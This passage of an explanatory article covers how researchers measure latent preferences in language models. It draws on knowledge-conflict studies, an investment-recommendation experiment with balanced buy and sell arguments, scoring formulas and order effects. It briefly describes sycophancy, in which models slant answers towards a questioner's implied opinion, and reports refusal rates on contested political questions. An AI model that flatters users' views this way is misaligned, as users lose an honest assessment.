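# Measuring a language model's latent preferences with balanced and imbalanced arguments

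## Why a model's preferences are measured indirectly

A latent preference is a systematic tilt in a large language model's choices that the arguments in the prompt do not explain. A model can have one even if it gives a neutral answer when asked for its view, so researchers look for latent preferences by having the model decide a hypothetical case with matched arguments on both sides. They then strengthen the arguments against the chosen option and see whether the choice changes.

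A prompt might name a large listed company and give a model two reasons to buy its shares, each with a forecast that the price will rise by 5%, and two reasons to sell them, each with a forecast that it will fall by 5%. The model may answer only "buy" or "sell". If it answers "buy" ten times out of ten, with the reasons shuffled each time, the forecasts cannot explain the choice, since they cancel out. One obvious explanation, though not the only one, is what the model absorbed about the company in training. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested six models on cases of this kind in *Your AI, Not Your View*. They warn that an investment firm that wants to favour energy companies could end up with recommendations that drift towards technology companies because the model leans that way.

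A stated answer is what a model says when asked directly for its view or its general priorities. A scenario choice is the option it picks in a concrete case, such as "buy" in the example above. That example is a forced choice because the model must answer "buy" or "sell" and cannot give a neutral reply. It is also a balanced scenario because it offers equally many arguments for each option, and the experimenter means them to be equally strong. Adding a third reason to sell, or changing the forecast fall from 5% to 10%, would make it an imbalanced scenario. Removing the reasons to buy would make it a one-sided scenario.

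A model's parametric knowledge is what it absorbed in training, as opposed to what the prompt supplies. The term comes from the model's parameters, the numerical weights that training adjusts. A knowledge conflict arises when parametric knowledge clashes with the prompt, or when parts of the prompt clash with each other. In the share case, parts of the prompt clash by design. The prompt may also clash with the model's parametric knowledge if training taught it to associate the company strongly with success.

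### Why not simply ask?

A researcher could ask a model directly whether it prefers large companies to small ones or supports stricter gun laws, but on contested subjects the model sometimes refuses to take a side. *MILLSTONE* (Triedman and Shmatikov, 2025) tested nine leading models of the time with neutrally worded questions from a set of 107 contentious issues. Anthropic's Claude models, especially Claude Opus 4, refused to take a side on legal abortion in 37.8% of cases, on sanctuary cities (US cities that limit their cooperation with immigration enforcement) in 68.9%, and on gun control in 83.3%. Refusals fell sharply when the prompt contained any arguments, even if they were equally divided between the two sides.

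Scenarios are attractive because models refuse to answer them less often than direct questions. But a model that won't give an opinion on gun control, yet picks a side when the prompt includes four arguments about it, may be treating the request as a different task, closer to judging a debate than to giving an opinion.

A neutral answer is harder to interpret than a refusal, which is at least visible in the data. Developers can train a model to reply even-handedly on contested topics. The stated answer then reflects that training and may not match what the model chooses when a task requires a decision. A question can also reveal the questioner's opinion. Triedman and Shmatikov cite earlier experiments in which models slanted their output towards a judgement that the prompt expressed or implied, a tendency that researchers call sycophancy. If an investor asks why small companies are the better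 bet, the model may well agree regardless of its own preference.

The wording of a question can affect a model's answer even when the question contains no opinion to agree with. According to Triedman and Shmatikov, Röttger and colleagues showed in 2024 that slightly rephrasing a question without changing its meaning can alter the political stance a model expresses, and that a multiple-choice question can produce a different stance from an open one. This is possibly because the training material contradicts itself and different phrasings draw on different parts of it. However, Moore and colleagues, also in 2024, found that large models were fairly consistent in their value judgements across paraphrases and languages.

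An indirect test still has some of these problems. A scenario also has a particular wording, and Röttger and colleagues found that forced multiple choice is one of the features models are sensitive to. But a scenario gives a countable outcome in a case where the user has expressed no opinion and the permitted answers don't include a polite refusal.

### From knowledge conflicts to preferences

The method grew out of research on what a language model does when a retrieved document contradicts its parametric knowledge, a question that arose as developers began connecting models to search engines and other tools. Early experiments suggested that models mostly ignore the document. In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) suspected that models did this because the text was incoherent. Researchers had typically made the documents by swapping one name for another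 in an existing passage, which produced sentences in which London is the capital of the USA and has the Washington Monument.

Xie and colleagues therefore built their conflicts out of coherent prose. They asked a model a factual question without giving it any documents, and had it write an answer and the background supporting it. They then picked a competing answer and had ChatGPT write a passage in its favour. A separate model checked that each passage supported its answer. Finally, the researchers showed the original model its own passage and dropped the question if the answer changed, reasoning that the model had held no firm belief. The answer changed in 0.7% to 16.6% of cases, depending on the model and the question set.

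The questions came from PopQA, a collection about facts in Wikidata, and from StrategyQA, a collection of true-or-false questions that take several steps of reasoning. Each time, the model chose between its remembered answer, the competing answer and "uncertain". The score was the memorisation ratio,

$$M_R = \frac{f_m}{f_m + f_c}$$

where $f_m$ counts choices of the remembered answer and $f_c$ counts choices of the competing one. Answers of "uncertain" drop out, so the ratio shows which way a model leans when it takes a side, and 50% means no lean. These are the ratios, in per cent, for five of the eight models on PopQA, with different numbers of passages for and against the remembered answer:

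| Model | 0 for, 2 against | 1 for, 2 against | 1 for, 1 against | 2 for, 2 against | 2 for, 1 against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 3.7 | 30.0 | 43.0 | 63.3 | 86.2 |
| GPT-4 | 8.9 | 50.3 | 65.4 | 75.4 | 91.0 |
| PaLM2 | 15.8 | 15.8 | 56.8 | 53.9 | 69.9 |
| Llama2-70B | 3.0 | 21.6 | 58.4 | 62.9 | 72.9 |
| Vicuna-33B | 4.6 | 49.5 | 51.7 | 75.7 | 87.7 |

GPT-4 kept its remembered answer 8.9% of the time when the prompt contained only passages contradicting it, and 65.4% of the time when the prompt contained one passage on each side. Xie and colleagues called this confirmation bias, the psychologists' term for favouring evidence that fits existing beliefs. The bias was stronger on questions about widely read subjects, and GPT-4 kept its answer about 80% of the time on the most popular ones. This fits the idea that the model's choice depends on its memory, since it had presumably seen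 those facts more often in training.

The figures support a weaker conclusion than the term suggests, though. The amount of evidence mattered. When one passage supported the remembered answer and two opposed it, seven of the eight models sided with the majority more often than not on PopQA, although five of the eight mostly kept their remembered answer on StrategyQA. With one passage on each side, ChatGPT leaned slightly away from its memory on PopQA and split evenly on StrategyQA. ChatGPT is also the only model for which the same system wrote both passages. Every other model read its own text on one side and ChatGPT's on the other, so part of their lean towards remembered answers may have been a preference for a familiar style, but eight models are too few to settle this.

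All eight belong to an earlier generation, but current models still readily accept a lone contrary document. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) took questions that five recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, reliably answered correctly unaided, and added one document arguing for a wrong answer. On the questions from Xie and colleagues, and on most of the other sets, the models adopted the document's answer more than half the time. The GPT and Claude models kept to their parametric knowledge most often. Only about a third of responses mentioned the conflict, which is another reason to record what models choose as well as what they say. Luo and colleagues did not put supporting and contrary documents side by side, so their experiment provides no evidence about the lean that appeared in 2023 when models saw both.

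Lee and colleagues used that lean to infer a model's existing preference from the choice it made when a conflict was evenly divided. Xie and colleagues had worked in the opposite direction, first establishing what a model remembered and then observing how it handled the conflict.

The inversion works only if the effect is dependable, and Lee and colleagues describe the effect more strongly than the PopQA figures warrant. They say that models hold on to supporting evidence even when most of the facts go the other way. The effect must also carry over from facts to judgements. A question about the capital of France has a right answer, and a model that keeps a correct memory despite a fabricated passage is working as it should. But when a model is asked whether to buy a share, the answer "buy" might come from a belief about the company, a loose association between a famous name and success, or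 something closer to a taste for one type of investment.

### Precedents in psychology

Psychologists had already used people's responses to arguments to study their attitudes. Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*, gave supporters and opponents of capital punishment the same mixed evidence on whether it deters crime, and each side gave the study that supported its view a higher rating. Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, identified part of the mechanism. People spend longer on arguments that contradict their beliefs, search harder for refutations and end up judging those arguments weaker. Taber and Lodge (2006), in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, found a similar pattern for affirmative action and gun control. If attitudes affect how people judge arguments, psychologists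 can infer the attitudes from the judgements. Saucier and Miller (2003), in *The Persuasiveness of Racial Arguments as a Subtle Measure of Racism*, used this principle in a questionnaire. White American undergraduates read short arguments for conclusions favourable or unfavourable to Black people, and rated how well each argument supported its conclusion, not whether they agreed with the conclusion. Their scores correlated moderately with an established racism questionnaire (r = 0.41) and hardly at all with a measure of the need for social approval (r = −0.03). Scores were similar when the test was repeated two weeks later (r = 0.81).

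Saucier and Miller could check their inference against other questionnaires and against behaviour, but research on human attitudes has not settled what an indirect measure detects. Tormala and Rucker (2025), in *Attitudes*, describe a dispute over whether people lack access to some of their attitudes or know them and are reluctant to report them. Most researchers hold that people can store attitudes in memory and retrieve them, but some argue that people construct an attitude whenever a question calls for one. One prompt could likewise produce a lean in a model that another prompt would not.

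### What a consistent choice could come from

A lean need not involve any mishandling of the evidence. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, found that people do sometimes move to more extreme positions after examining mixed evidence, but infrequently, and Benoît and Dubra (2016), in *A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization*, argue that such movement is consistent with an unbiased evaluation of the evidence. For a balanced scenario the possibility is easy to see from Bayes' rule:

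$$\text{odds after the arguments} = \text{odds before} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly the arguments, taken together, favour one option. Perfectly matched arguments have a ratio of 1, so they leave the odds unchanged. Suppose a model initially estimates a 55% chance that the share will rise. Its estimate will still be 55% after it reads the arguments. If it always picks the likelier outcome, it will answer "buy" ten times out of ten, even though it weighed the arguments correctly and its initial lean was small.

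Two sides with equal numbers of arguments and equal forecasts may not be equally persuasive. If the reasons to buy are more specific or better written, a model with no preference could still choose "buy" every time.

The order of passages in a prompt can also produce a consistent choice. With one passage on each side, Xie and colleagues found that Llama2-7B kept its remembered answer on PopQA 33.3% of the time when the supporting passage came first and 82.8% when it came last. GPT-4's rate changed only from 60.9% to 62.7%. An experimenter who always used the same order would have concluded that Llama2-7B clearly leaned toward or against its remembered answer, depending on the order used. The method therefore has to determine whether a consistent choice comes from a preference, the arguments, or the format of the test.

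## Writing matched arguments for both sides

An experimenter tries to rule out the arguments and the format as explanations for the model's choice by carefully choosing the cases, writing matched arguments for each option, wording the question neutrally, varying the order and limiting the permitted answers.

### Choosing companies and inventing the evidence

Lee and colleagues started with 427 companies that had stayed in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, for the previous five years. They wanted companies that were probably familiar to the models, partly because models produce fewer false claims about familiar subjects. This choice limits what the test can measure about company size, because even the smaller companies in the comparison were big enough to belong to the index.

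Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, then wrote four reasons to buy each company's shares and four reasons to sell them, for a total of 3,416 arguments. Half were qualitative and described invented events. In one, Microsoft is about to announce a quantum computing service after a secret pilot programme. The other half were quantitative and used made-up financial figures. In one, eBay spends more on marketing without gaining active buyers, and its profit margin shrinks. The instructions required every argument to state an effect of exactly 5% on the share price.

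Using invented events instead of real news avoids hindsight. If Microsoft really had launched the service, a model might have learned from its training data how the share price moved afterwards, and this would affect its answer.

Lee and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro write the arguments for both sides. They chose a model outside their test group so that no tested model would judge its own writing, but one of the six tested models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, belongs to the same family. Any style the two models share shouldn't matter much, since Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote both sides, but shared views on which companies have a bright future could matter more.

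### The Diamondback Energy prompt

One of the prompts concerns Diamondback Energy, a US oil and gas producer. It requests an investment decision and gives the company's name and ticker symbol, followed by two reasons to buy:

- Diamondback has negotiated a joint venture that will lower the cost of handling water at its wells, and the savings should lift the share price by 5%.
- Its shares trade at 8.2 times forecast earnings, while those of similar companies trade at 8.61 times. A valuation in line with its peers would mean a 5% rise.

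Two reasons to sell come next:

- Early wells on newly acquired land have produced less than expected. The company may have to lower its growth targets, which could reduce the share price by 5%.
- Diamondback has protected only 35% of its oil production over the next two quarters against price changes, while its peers average 60%. The extra risk justifies a 5% cut in the target price.

The request is neutral in that it contains no hint of what the user thinks or already owns. The format excludes "hold", the third option analysts normally have.

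In the example that Lee and colleagues print, the model chose "buy" and explained that the positive factors outweighed the negative ones. But the four forecasts add up to zero, so the explanation does not account for the choice. This may be partly because the answer format puts the decision before the reason, so the model gives an answer and then writes a justification for it. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, put the decision last when they had models judge legal disputes. Only 35 of about 24,000 responses failed to name a winner clearly, although the choice of winner occasionally seemed to contradict the reasoning before it.

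The model may instead have chosen "buy" for Diamondback because the buy arguments were stronger. The joint venture is a completed deal, and the valuation argument implies a 5% rise, since 8.61 is 5% more than 8.2. On the sell side, the argument about the wells relies on a preliminary report that "could" require lower targets and "potentially" cause a "modest" change in sentiment. The argument about oil prices gives no calculation that leads to 5%, and the lack of protection hurts the company only if oil gets cheaper. An analyst with no opinion of Diamondback could reasonably choose "buy" on this evidence. One prompt can't show whether the buy arguments were also stronger for the other 426 companies, but it does show that the instructions allowed this imbalance.

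### Taking arguments from a debate site

Experimenters can avoid the habits of a generating model by using arguments that people wrote. For an experiment on human readers in *Differential Bias*, Palomino, Potthast and colleagues (2022) drew on 12,000 arguments about 465 topics from debatepedia.org. Each argument is labeled with its topic, its side and its frame, meaning the aspect of the issue it addresses, such as international law in a debate about the death penalty. The researchers built each text from four arguments in random order, all with the same frame and each two or three sentences long. Matching the frames keeps one side from discussing morality while the other discusses cost. The Diamondback prompt does not match frames, since its buy side is about costs and valuation and its sell side is about geology and oil prices.

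Human-written arguments are harder to standardise in other ways. In a text on tidal energy, one of the four arguments against it is mostly a case for nuclear power. Another is that the only major tidal station in operation produces 240 megawatts, far less than a large coal or nuclear plant. Each counts as one argument, but the second is much more relevant to tidal energy. Human-written arguments also lack a common unit of strength comparable to the 5% price effect. If they come from a public website, a model may have seen them during training.

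An experimenter also can't rely on reading the scenarios to tell whether they are fair. Palomino and colleagues had 571 crowd workers compare two texts on the same topic and decide which was more one-sided, or whether they were equally so. Without training or hints, the workers were right 38% of the time, only slightly better than guessing among three answers. Workers who had received an explanation and passed a short test reached 58% on the same kind of question. When workers first had to label every argument as for or against and saw the labels in colour, accuracy was 64% without training and 74% with it. Some workers judged the texts by their emotional tone or by how factual they seemed, so their impression of balance did not depend only on the number of arguments on each side.

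### Equal numbers, unequal arguments

Suttle and Lillis measured how much the quality of an argument can matter when both sides have the same number of arguments. They used 15 appeal cases in which the judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four models wrote arguments for both parties, with instructions to be as convincing as possible. Twenty model configurations then judged the cases, each time reading one argument for each party, with the two arguments written by different models.

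The researchers assigned the authors to the parties at random, so each author would have won about half its contests if the quality of the writing had made no difference. The stronger author in a pair won between 58% and about 70% of the time on average, depending on the judge. The strongest author beat the weakest from 63% to more than 90% of the time. A scenario with one argument on each side can therefore have a predictable winner even if the judging model prefers neither party.

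The content of the arguments contributed to these wins, as well as their style. Suttle and Lillis had a model argue against itself and gave one version a summary of the arguments from the real case. The informed version won more often in all eight comparisons, though the differences were small and only one was statistically significant by itself. Still, matching arguments for length and tone does not match them for content.

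In the investment experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote all the arguments, so differences between authors can't affect the result. But it may write better arguments for some companies than for others. Suppose its training data covered technology firms more thoroughly than chemical producers, and it therefore gives more specific reasons to buy technology shares. A tested model that can distinguish strong arguments from weak ones will then buy those shares more often, and the experimenter will conclude that it prefers technology. Agreement among the six tested models would not rule this out, because they all received the same arguments. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they relied on a single generator and that their design can't fully capture its biases.

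Differences between the tested models are easier to interpret. If one model favours energy companies and another doesn't, the arguments alone can't explain the difference, because both models saw the same ones. But the models may differ in how well they recognise a strong argument rather than in what they prefer.

The problem also affects a separate set of arguments that Lee and colleagues used to compare investment styles. A momentum investor expects a recent price trend to continue, while a contrarian expects it to reverse. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote one argument for each view, and each view supported buying as often as selling, so a general tendency to answer "buy" would cancel out, but differences in persuasiveness would not. In an example about Apple, the momentum argument is that the price has fallen below a widely watched average and that trend-following funds will push it down further.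 The contrarian argument is that the recent fall has gone too far and that a recovery is due. Only the contrarian argument thus includes a reply to the other. Contrarian arguments will often have this advantage, because they start from the trend and explain why it will end.

### Swapping the company names

One remedy is to keep the arguments fixed and change the name of the company. Suppose an experimenter has one set of arguments written for a technology firm and another written for an energy firm. Each set contains reasons to buy and reasons to sell. The experimenter presents both sets under both names and counts how often the model answers "buy". These figures are invented for illustration:

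| | Technology firm's name | Energy firm's name |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments written for the technology firm | 80% | 70% |
| Arguments written for the energy firm | 60% | 50% |

The original test would compare only the matched cases, 80% and 50%, and find a preference for the technology firm of 30 percentage points. The other two cells can be used to separate the effect of the name from the effect of the arguments. Changing only the name makes a difference of 10 points in either row, and changing only the arguments makes a difference of 20 points in either column, so two thirds of the apparent preference came from how the arguments were written.

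In practice, the name could matter a great deal with one set of arguments and hardly at all with the other, perhaps because some combinations of name and argument are implausible. A water venture in the Delaware Basin, an oil-producing region, makes sense for Diamondback but not for a software company. A model might reject the argument because it doesn't fit the company, and the experimenter could mistake this for a preference against the company.

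Swaps between companies in the same industry largely avoid this problem. They can test whether a model prefers a famous oil producer to an obscure one, but not whether it prefers technology to energy. Comparing industries requires more general arguments that are plausible for either company, such as arguments about costs, debt or valuation. An invented company can also be used for comparison, because the model has learned nothing specific about it. If the model still answers "buy" for the invented company most of the time, the arguments or the answer format probably favour buying.

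The experimenter can also mirror the arguments within a case. The Diamondback valuation argument becomes a reason to sell if the shares still trade at 8.2 times earnings but the peer average is 7.79, which implies a 5% fall. The two versions have almost the same wording and the same arithmetic, so neither has an obvious advantage in style. They can't appear in the same prompt, because they contradict each other about the peer average. But the experimenter can write a second argument, mirror it too, and pair the "buy" version of each argument with the "sell" version of the other in separate trials. A model that leans towards "buy" in both pairings is unlikely to be responding to the quality of one argument.

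### Rating the strength of arguments

Another approach is to measure the strength of each argument and pair those that score alike. Raters usually find it easier to say which of two arguments is better than to give each one a mark, so researchers collect many such comparisons and convert them into a scale. The Bradley-Terry model is a standard way to do this. It gives each argument $i$ a positive strength $\gamma_i$, and the probability that a rater prefers argument $i$ to argument $j$ is

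$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{\gamma_i}{\gamma_i + \gamma_j}$$

If one argument has a strength of 3 and another a strength of 1, raters should prefer the stronger one 75% of the time. Two arguments of equal strength should each win half of their comparisons with each other. A statistical procedure finds the strengths that best fit all the judgements, so even arguments that nobody compared directly can be compared by their strengths.

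Paying people to make thousands of comparisons is expensive, but a language model could make them instead. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin, 2026) tested 12 models on 13,952 comparisons among 1,271 arguments that crowd workers had already judged. The best model, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, agreed with the workers on 53% of the comparisons, compared with 36% for random answers. Its overall ranking correlated moderately with the human ranking (0.33 to 0.48, depending on the measure). Some of the disagreement may come from the human data, since only one worker judged each pair. Two other models chose the second argument too often, and their rankings had almost no relation to the human ranking.

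Length can affect such ratings too. *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (2025) compared models' rankings of arguments from online debates with those of a formal method based on which arguments support or attack each other. With plain instructions, the models did better on short arguments than on long ones. A model's ratings are therefore a poor basis for pairing a short argument with a long one.

The main problem is circularity, which better accuracy would not solve. To match a reason to buy with a reason to sell, the rater has to compare them, and its opinion of the company can influence the comparison. Suppose the rating model and the tested model both favour technology firms. The rater overestimates the reasons to buy a technology share, so the experimenter pairs them with reasons to sell that are actually stronger. The tested model's preference for technology offsets the weakness of the reasons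 to buy, so it chooses each side about equally often and the experimenter concludes that it has no preference. A tested model with no preference would choose "sell" and appear to dislike technology.

Human raters' own views can also affect how strong they judge an argument to be. Saucier and Miller relied on this effect to infer racial attitudes from ratings of argument strength. Hiding the company's name from the raters would help, as would using raters with known and opposing views. A name swap needs neither precaution because it compares a set of arguments only with itself.

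### The order of the arguments and the answers

Recent experiments have produced conflicting results on whether earlier or later evidence has more influence. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) reports that seven models, with 8 billion to 120 billion parameters, relied too heavily on the first of several contradictory pieces of evidence, whatever it contained. In *Words Speak Louder Than Order* (2026), Google's Gemma 4 also favoured the first position in all ten versions of a test, although the effect was five times as large in some versions as in others. By contrast, *When Text and Numbers Disagree* (2026) found that evidence generally carried more weight when it came later in the prompt. In that experiment, the Qwen3 models tended to be more sensitive to order than the Gemma model.

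Suttle and Lillis found both tendencies among their legal judges. They took the trials in which GPT-4o had argued against GPT-5.1 and ran them again with the parties and their arguments in reverse order. Seven of the 20 configurations showed a statistically significant preference for a position. Two favoured the party that came first and five favoured the one that came second. (The paper's text counts eight, but the figures for the extra one, a Gemini model, show no significant preference.)

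Reversing the order of the arguments changed the winner in 11% to 58% of trials, depending on the configuration. Some of these changes are ordinary variation between runs. When the prompt contained no arguments, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave its most common answer in about 92% of runs, so two runs of an identical prompt would disagree in roughly 8% to 15% of cases. Its reversal rate of 11% is therefore no evidence of an order effect. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its most common answer in 97% of runs, which implies disagreement in 3% to 6% of cases, but reversing the order changed 18% of its decisions. These trials used the most unequal pair of authors, and order might matter more when the arguments are closely matched, as they should be in a balanced scenario.

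The order of the answer options can have a separate effect. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), most models showed only small order effects, but GPT-5-mini leaned towards the first option by 15.8 percentage points when it restated its answer freely, and towards the last option by 12.9 points in a forced choice. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) tested whether such leans come from an option's position or its label. With a long list of options numbered in reverse, the models still favoured those near the top, so a preference for low numbers could not explain the result.

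Lee and colleagues repeated each investment decision ten times "with the evidence order randomized in each trial". It is unclear whether the two sides changed places or only the arguments within each side were reordered. The Diamondback prompt lists the reasons to buy first. If every trial did this, a model that favors whichever side comes first would appear to prefer buying.

Randomising the order of the sides prevents a preference for the first or second position from consistently helping the same option, but only on average. If a coin toss decides which side comes first in each of ten trials, about a third of companies will have one side first in at least seven of them. These imbalances largely cancel out across hundreds of companies, provided the score records the direction of each lean. For a single company, it is safer to present each side first in exactly five trials.

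A more thorough option is to use every possible order. *Bias by Necessity* (2026) argues mathematically that models which process text from left to right must depend on order, and that removing this dependence exactly requires computation that grows with the factorial of the number of items. This is feasible for four arguments, which have only 24 orders, but eight have 40,320. The paper also claims that such models unavoidably prefer early items, which is hard to reconcile with the five legal judges that favoured the second party.

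Shuffling the order of the arguments does not remove differences in their quality. It can also hide how a model chooses. A model that always picks the first side will choose "buy" in about half the trials, as will a model that answers at random or one that weighs the arguments and finds them equal. The experimenter can identify the model that always picks the first side by reporting results separately for each order, because it will choose "buy" every time the buy side comes first and never when it comes second.

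Reporting results separately for each order is also useful when a model does have a preference. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) found that models were less likely to abandon a remembered answer if the evidence confirming it came first. Suppose a model answers "buy" in 90% of trials when the buy side comes first and in 50% when it comes second. The average of 70% suggests a moderate preference for buying, but the model favors buying only when the buy side comes first.

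## Scoring choices when the arguments are balanced

A single answer to a balanced scenario can't show whether a model has a preference, because a model without one must still answer "buy" or "sell". Lee and colleagues therefore gave each model every case ten times and counted the answers. For the version they presented at a conference on AI in finance in November 2025, they ran the set of ten trials three times.

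The answers to a case can differ from one run to the next for two reasons. One is the shuffled order of the arguments. The other is the temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks a word other than the likeliest one. At temperature 0 it always picks the likeliest word, and at temperature 1 it picks each word as often as its own probabilities dictate. Lee and colleagues used 0.6. If a model chooses directly between two words, temperature changes the odds as follows:

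$$\text{odds at temperature } T = (\text{odds at temperature } 1)^{1/T}$$

Suppose a model answers "buy" 70% of the time at temperature 1. At temperature 0.6, it would answer "buy" about 80% of the time. At temperature 0, it would answer "buy" every time, unless reordering the arguments reversed its preference. The counts therefore show the direction of a preference more reliably than its size, and two experiments at different temperatures can give the same model quite different scores.

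### Two scores for the same ten answers

The paper exists in two versions that turn the counts into a score differently. In an earlier text, Lee and colleagues took the absolute value of the difference between the two counts:

$$\text{absolute score} = \frac{|N_{\text{buy}} - N_{\text{sell}}|}{N}$$

Here $N$ is the number of trials. In the conference version they kept the sign:

$$\text{bias score} = \frac{N_{\text{buy}} - N_{\text{sell}}}{N}$$

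If a model answers "buy" seven times and "sell" three times for a company, its absolute score and bias score are both 0.4. If it answers "buy" three times and "sell" seven times, the absolute score is still 0.4, but the bias score is −0.4. The absolute score measures how consistent the model is about a company, and the bias score also shows whether it favors buying or selling.

The absolute score has another peculiarity, which is that a model with no lean at all does not score 0. Imagine a model that tosses a fair coin for each answer. It will split ten answers evenly only about a quarter of the time (24.6%). A 6–4 split, in either direction, is more common (41.0%) and scores 0.2, and a 7–3 split (23.4%) scores 0.4. Since no split can score below 0, nothing offsets these positive values. For an even number of tosses $N$, the average absolute score is

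$$\binom{N}{N/2} \Big/ 2^N$$

which for ten tosses is 252/1024, or about 0.25. The average bias score is 0, because an excess of heads is as likely as an excess of tails. These are the averages to expect from ten trials when a model answers "buy" with a fixed probability:

| Probability of "buy" | Average absolute score | Average bias score |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.42 | −0.40 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0 |
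| 55% | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| 70% | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| 90% | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The absolute score barely changes with a slight lean. Moving from 50% to 55% raises it by 0.01, while the bias score rises by 0.10. The absolute score's floor also depends on the number of trials, falling to 0.14 with 30 tosses and 0.08 with 100. Absolute scores from experiments with different trial counts therefore aren't comparable.

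In the earlier text, GPT-4.1's average absolute scores for the eleven market sectors range from 0.34 for communication services to 0.48 for energy, on a scale from 0 to 1. Choosing at random would produce more than half of each average, even though the scores look like moderate preferences. GPT-4.1 clearly did not choose at random for every company, because its overall average is about 0.42, and ten random choices for each of 427 companies would almost always give an average between 0.22 and 0.28. It could reach 0.42 by giving its favoured answer about 70% of the time for every company, or by giving the same answer all ten times for 23% of the companies and choosing at random for the rest. These two patterns give the same average, so it would help to see the scores for individual companies as well.

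### Large and small companies

The two scores lead to different conclusions about company size. Lee and colleagues sorted the companies into four groups by market capitalisation, the total value of a company's shares. These are the average scores for the groups with the largest and the smallest companies:

| Model | Absolute score, largest | Absolute score, smallest | Bias score, largest | Bias score, smallest |
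|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.53 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.29 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| Mistral Small | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.09 | −0.16 |

For Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek-V3 the sign makes almost no difference, because both models answer "buy" for nearly every company. For GPT-4.1 the sign changes the finding. Its absolute scores are nearly the same for all four groups, and in the earlier text Lee and colleagues concluded that company size hardly affected its judgements. But its bias scores fall from 0.09 for the largest companies to −0.16 for the smallest, the widest gap among the six models. GPT-4.1 was about as consistent with small companies as with large ones, but it leaned towards buying the large ones and selling the small ones.

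Adding 1 to the bias score and dividing by 2 gives the share of "buy" answers. GPT-4.1 recommended buying the largest companies about 55% of the time and the smallest 42% of the time. For DeepSeek-V3, the shares are about 94% and 83%. Both models favour large companies, but which one favours them more depends on whether the shares are compared in percentage points or odds. The gap in percentage points is slightly smaller for DeepSeek-V3, but it had less room to go higher. Odds have no upper limit, and by that measure DeepSeek-V3 has the stronger preference. Its odds of answering "buy" are almost three times as high for the largest companies as for the smallest, compared with 1.7 times for GPT-4.1.

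The formula explains only part of the difference between the versions, which must also come from different runs. A group's average bias score can never exceed its average absolute score for the same answers, yet Llama 4 Scout has a bias score of 0.89 for the largest companies and an absolute score of 0.88. Using different runs probably had little effect, since the figures for Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek-V3 hardly changed.

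The repeated sets in the conference version give some idea of how reproducible the scores are. Each size group's average has a margin of between 0.01 and 0.07, and most margins are 0.04 or less. Each group contains a quarter of the companies, which at ten answers per company gives about 1,070 answers. If the model chose each answer by coin toss, chance alone would make the average vary by about 0.03 from one set to the next, so the margins are about what one would expect from reruns. They do not cover the uncertainty from having one generator write all the arguments, because any peculiarity in the arguments would recur in every set.

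Lee and colleagues conclude that the scores decline consistently as company size decreases. This is true except that, from the third group to the smallest, Llama 4 Scout's score rises from 0.82 to 0.84 and Mistral Small's from 0.09 to 0.10. Both changes are within the margins of error.

### Why a model might prefer large companies

Lee and colleagues attribute the preference to popularity. Training data contains more text about large, well-known companies, so models form stronger prior beliefs about them. CFA Institute (2026), a professional association for investment analysts, similarly explains that large firms get more coverage from analysts and the media, which can make a model's forecasts more confident and often more optimistic.

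The two scores can help to separate a model's confidence from its optimism. More text about a company should make a model more consistent, which would raise the absolute score, but it would raise the bias score only if the text were also favourable. DeepSeek-V3 fits the popularity account well, since it is both more consistent about large companies and more inclined to buy them. GPT-4.1 fits it less well, because it is more inclined to buy large companies without being noticeably more consistent about them (0.43 against 0.40). For this model, the tone or content of the text may matter more than the amount.

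A preference for large companies could also come from real knowledge about them. In *Uncovering Representation Bias for Investment Decisions in Open-Source Large Language Models*, Dimino, Saxena and colleagues (2025) had four Qwen models choose the better investment from pairs drawn from about 150 US firms, with no arguments supplied. Market capitalisation and free cash flow (the money left after a firm pays its running costs and investments) were among the strongest correlates of the models' confidence in a firm. When the question was about fundamentals such as profits and debt, the correlation with free cash flow was between 0.50 and 0.57. When it was about risk, two of the models had lower confidence in firms whose shares move more than the market. Dimino and colleagues interpret this pattern as a bias towards visible firms, though they also find that the models' confidence is partly grounded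 in financial facts. Large firms tend to be well known and to generate a lot of cash, so a correlation with size can't show which of the two a model responds to. Comparing famous and obscure firms with similar finances would be more informative.

### A general lean towards buying

Five of the six models in the investment experiment had positive bias scores in all four size groups. Llama 4 Scout recommended buying even the smallest companies 92% of the time. A single "buy" recommendation from it is therefore weak evidence that it prefers that company or its industry, because it would recommend buying nearly any other company in the index.

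A bias score for a group of companies combines the model's general lean towards one answer with its preference for that group. The simplest way to separate them is to subtract the model's overall score from the group's score. DeepSeek-V3 averages about 0.75 across the four size groups, so its score of 0.87 for the largest companies combines a general lean of about 0.75 with a size preference of about 0.12. GPT-4.1 averages −0.06, so its score of 0.09 for the largest companies includes a size preference of 0.15. Subtraction works less well near the limits of the scale. If a model's overall score is 0.95, no sector can score more than 0.05 above it, however strong the model's preferences among sectors.

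Some of the same researchers later made the general lean a measurement in its own right. Park, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Your AI, On a Dial*, add up the "buy" and "sell" answers for all 427 companies and calculate one bias score for the whole model:

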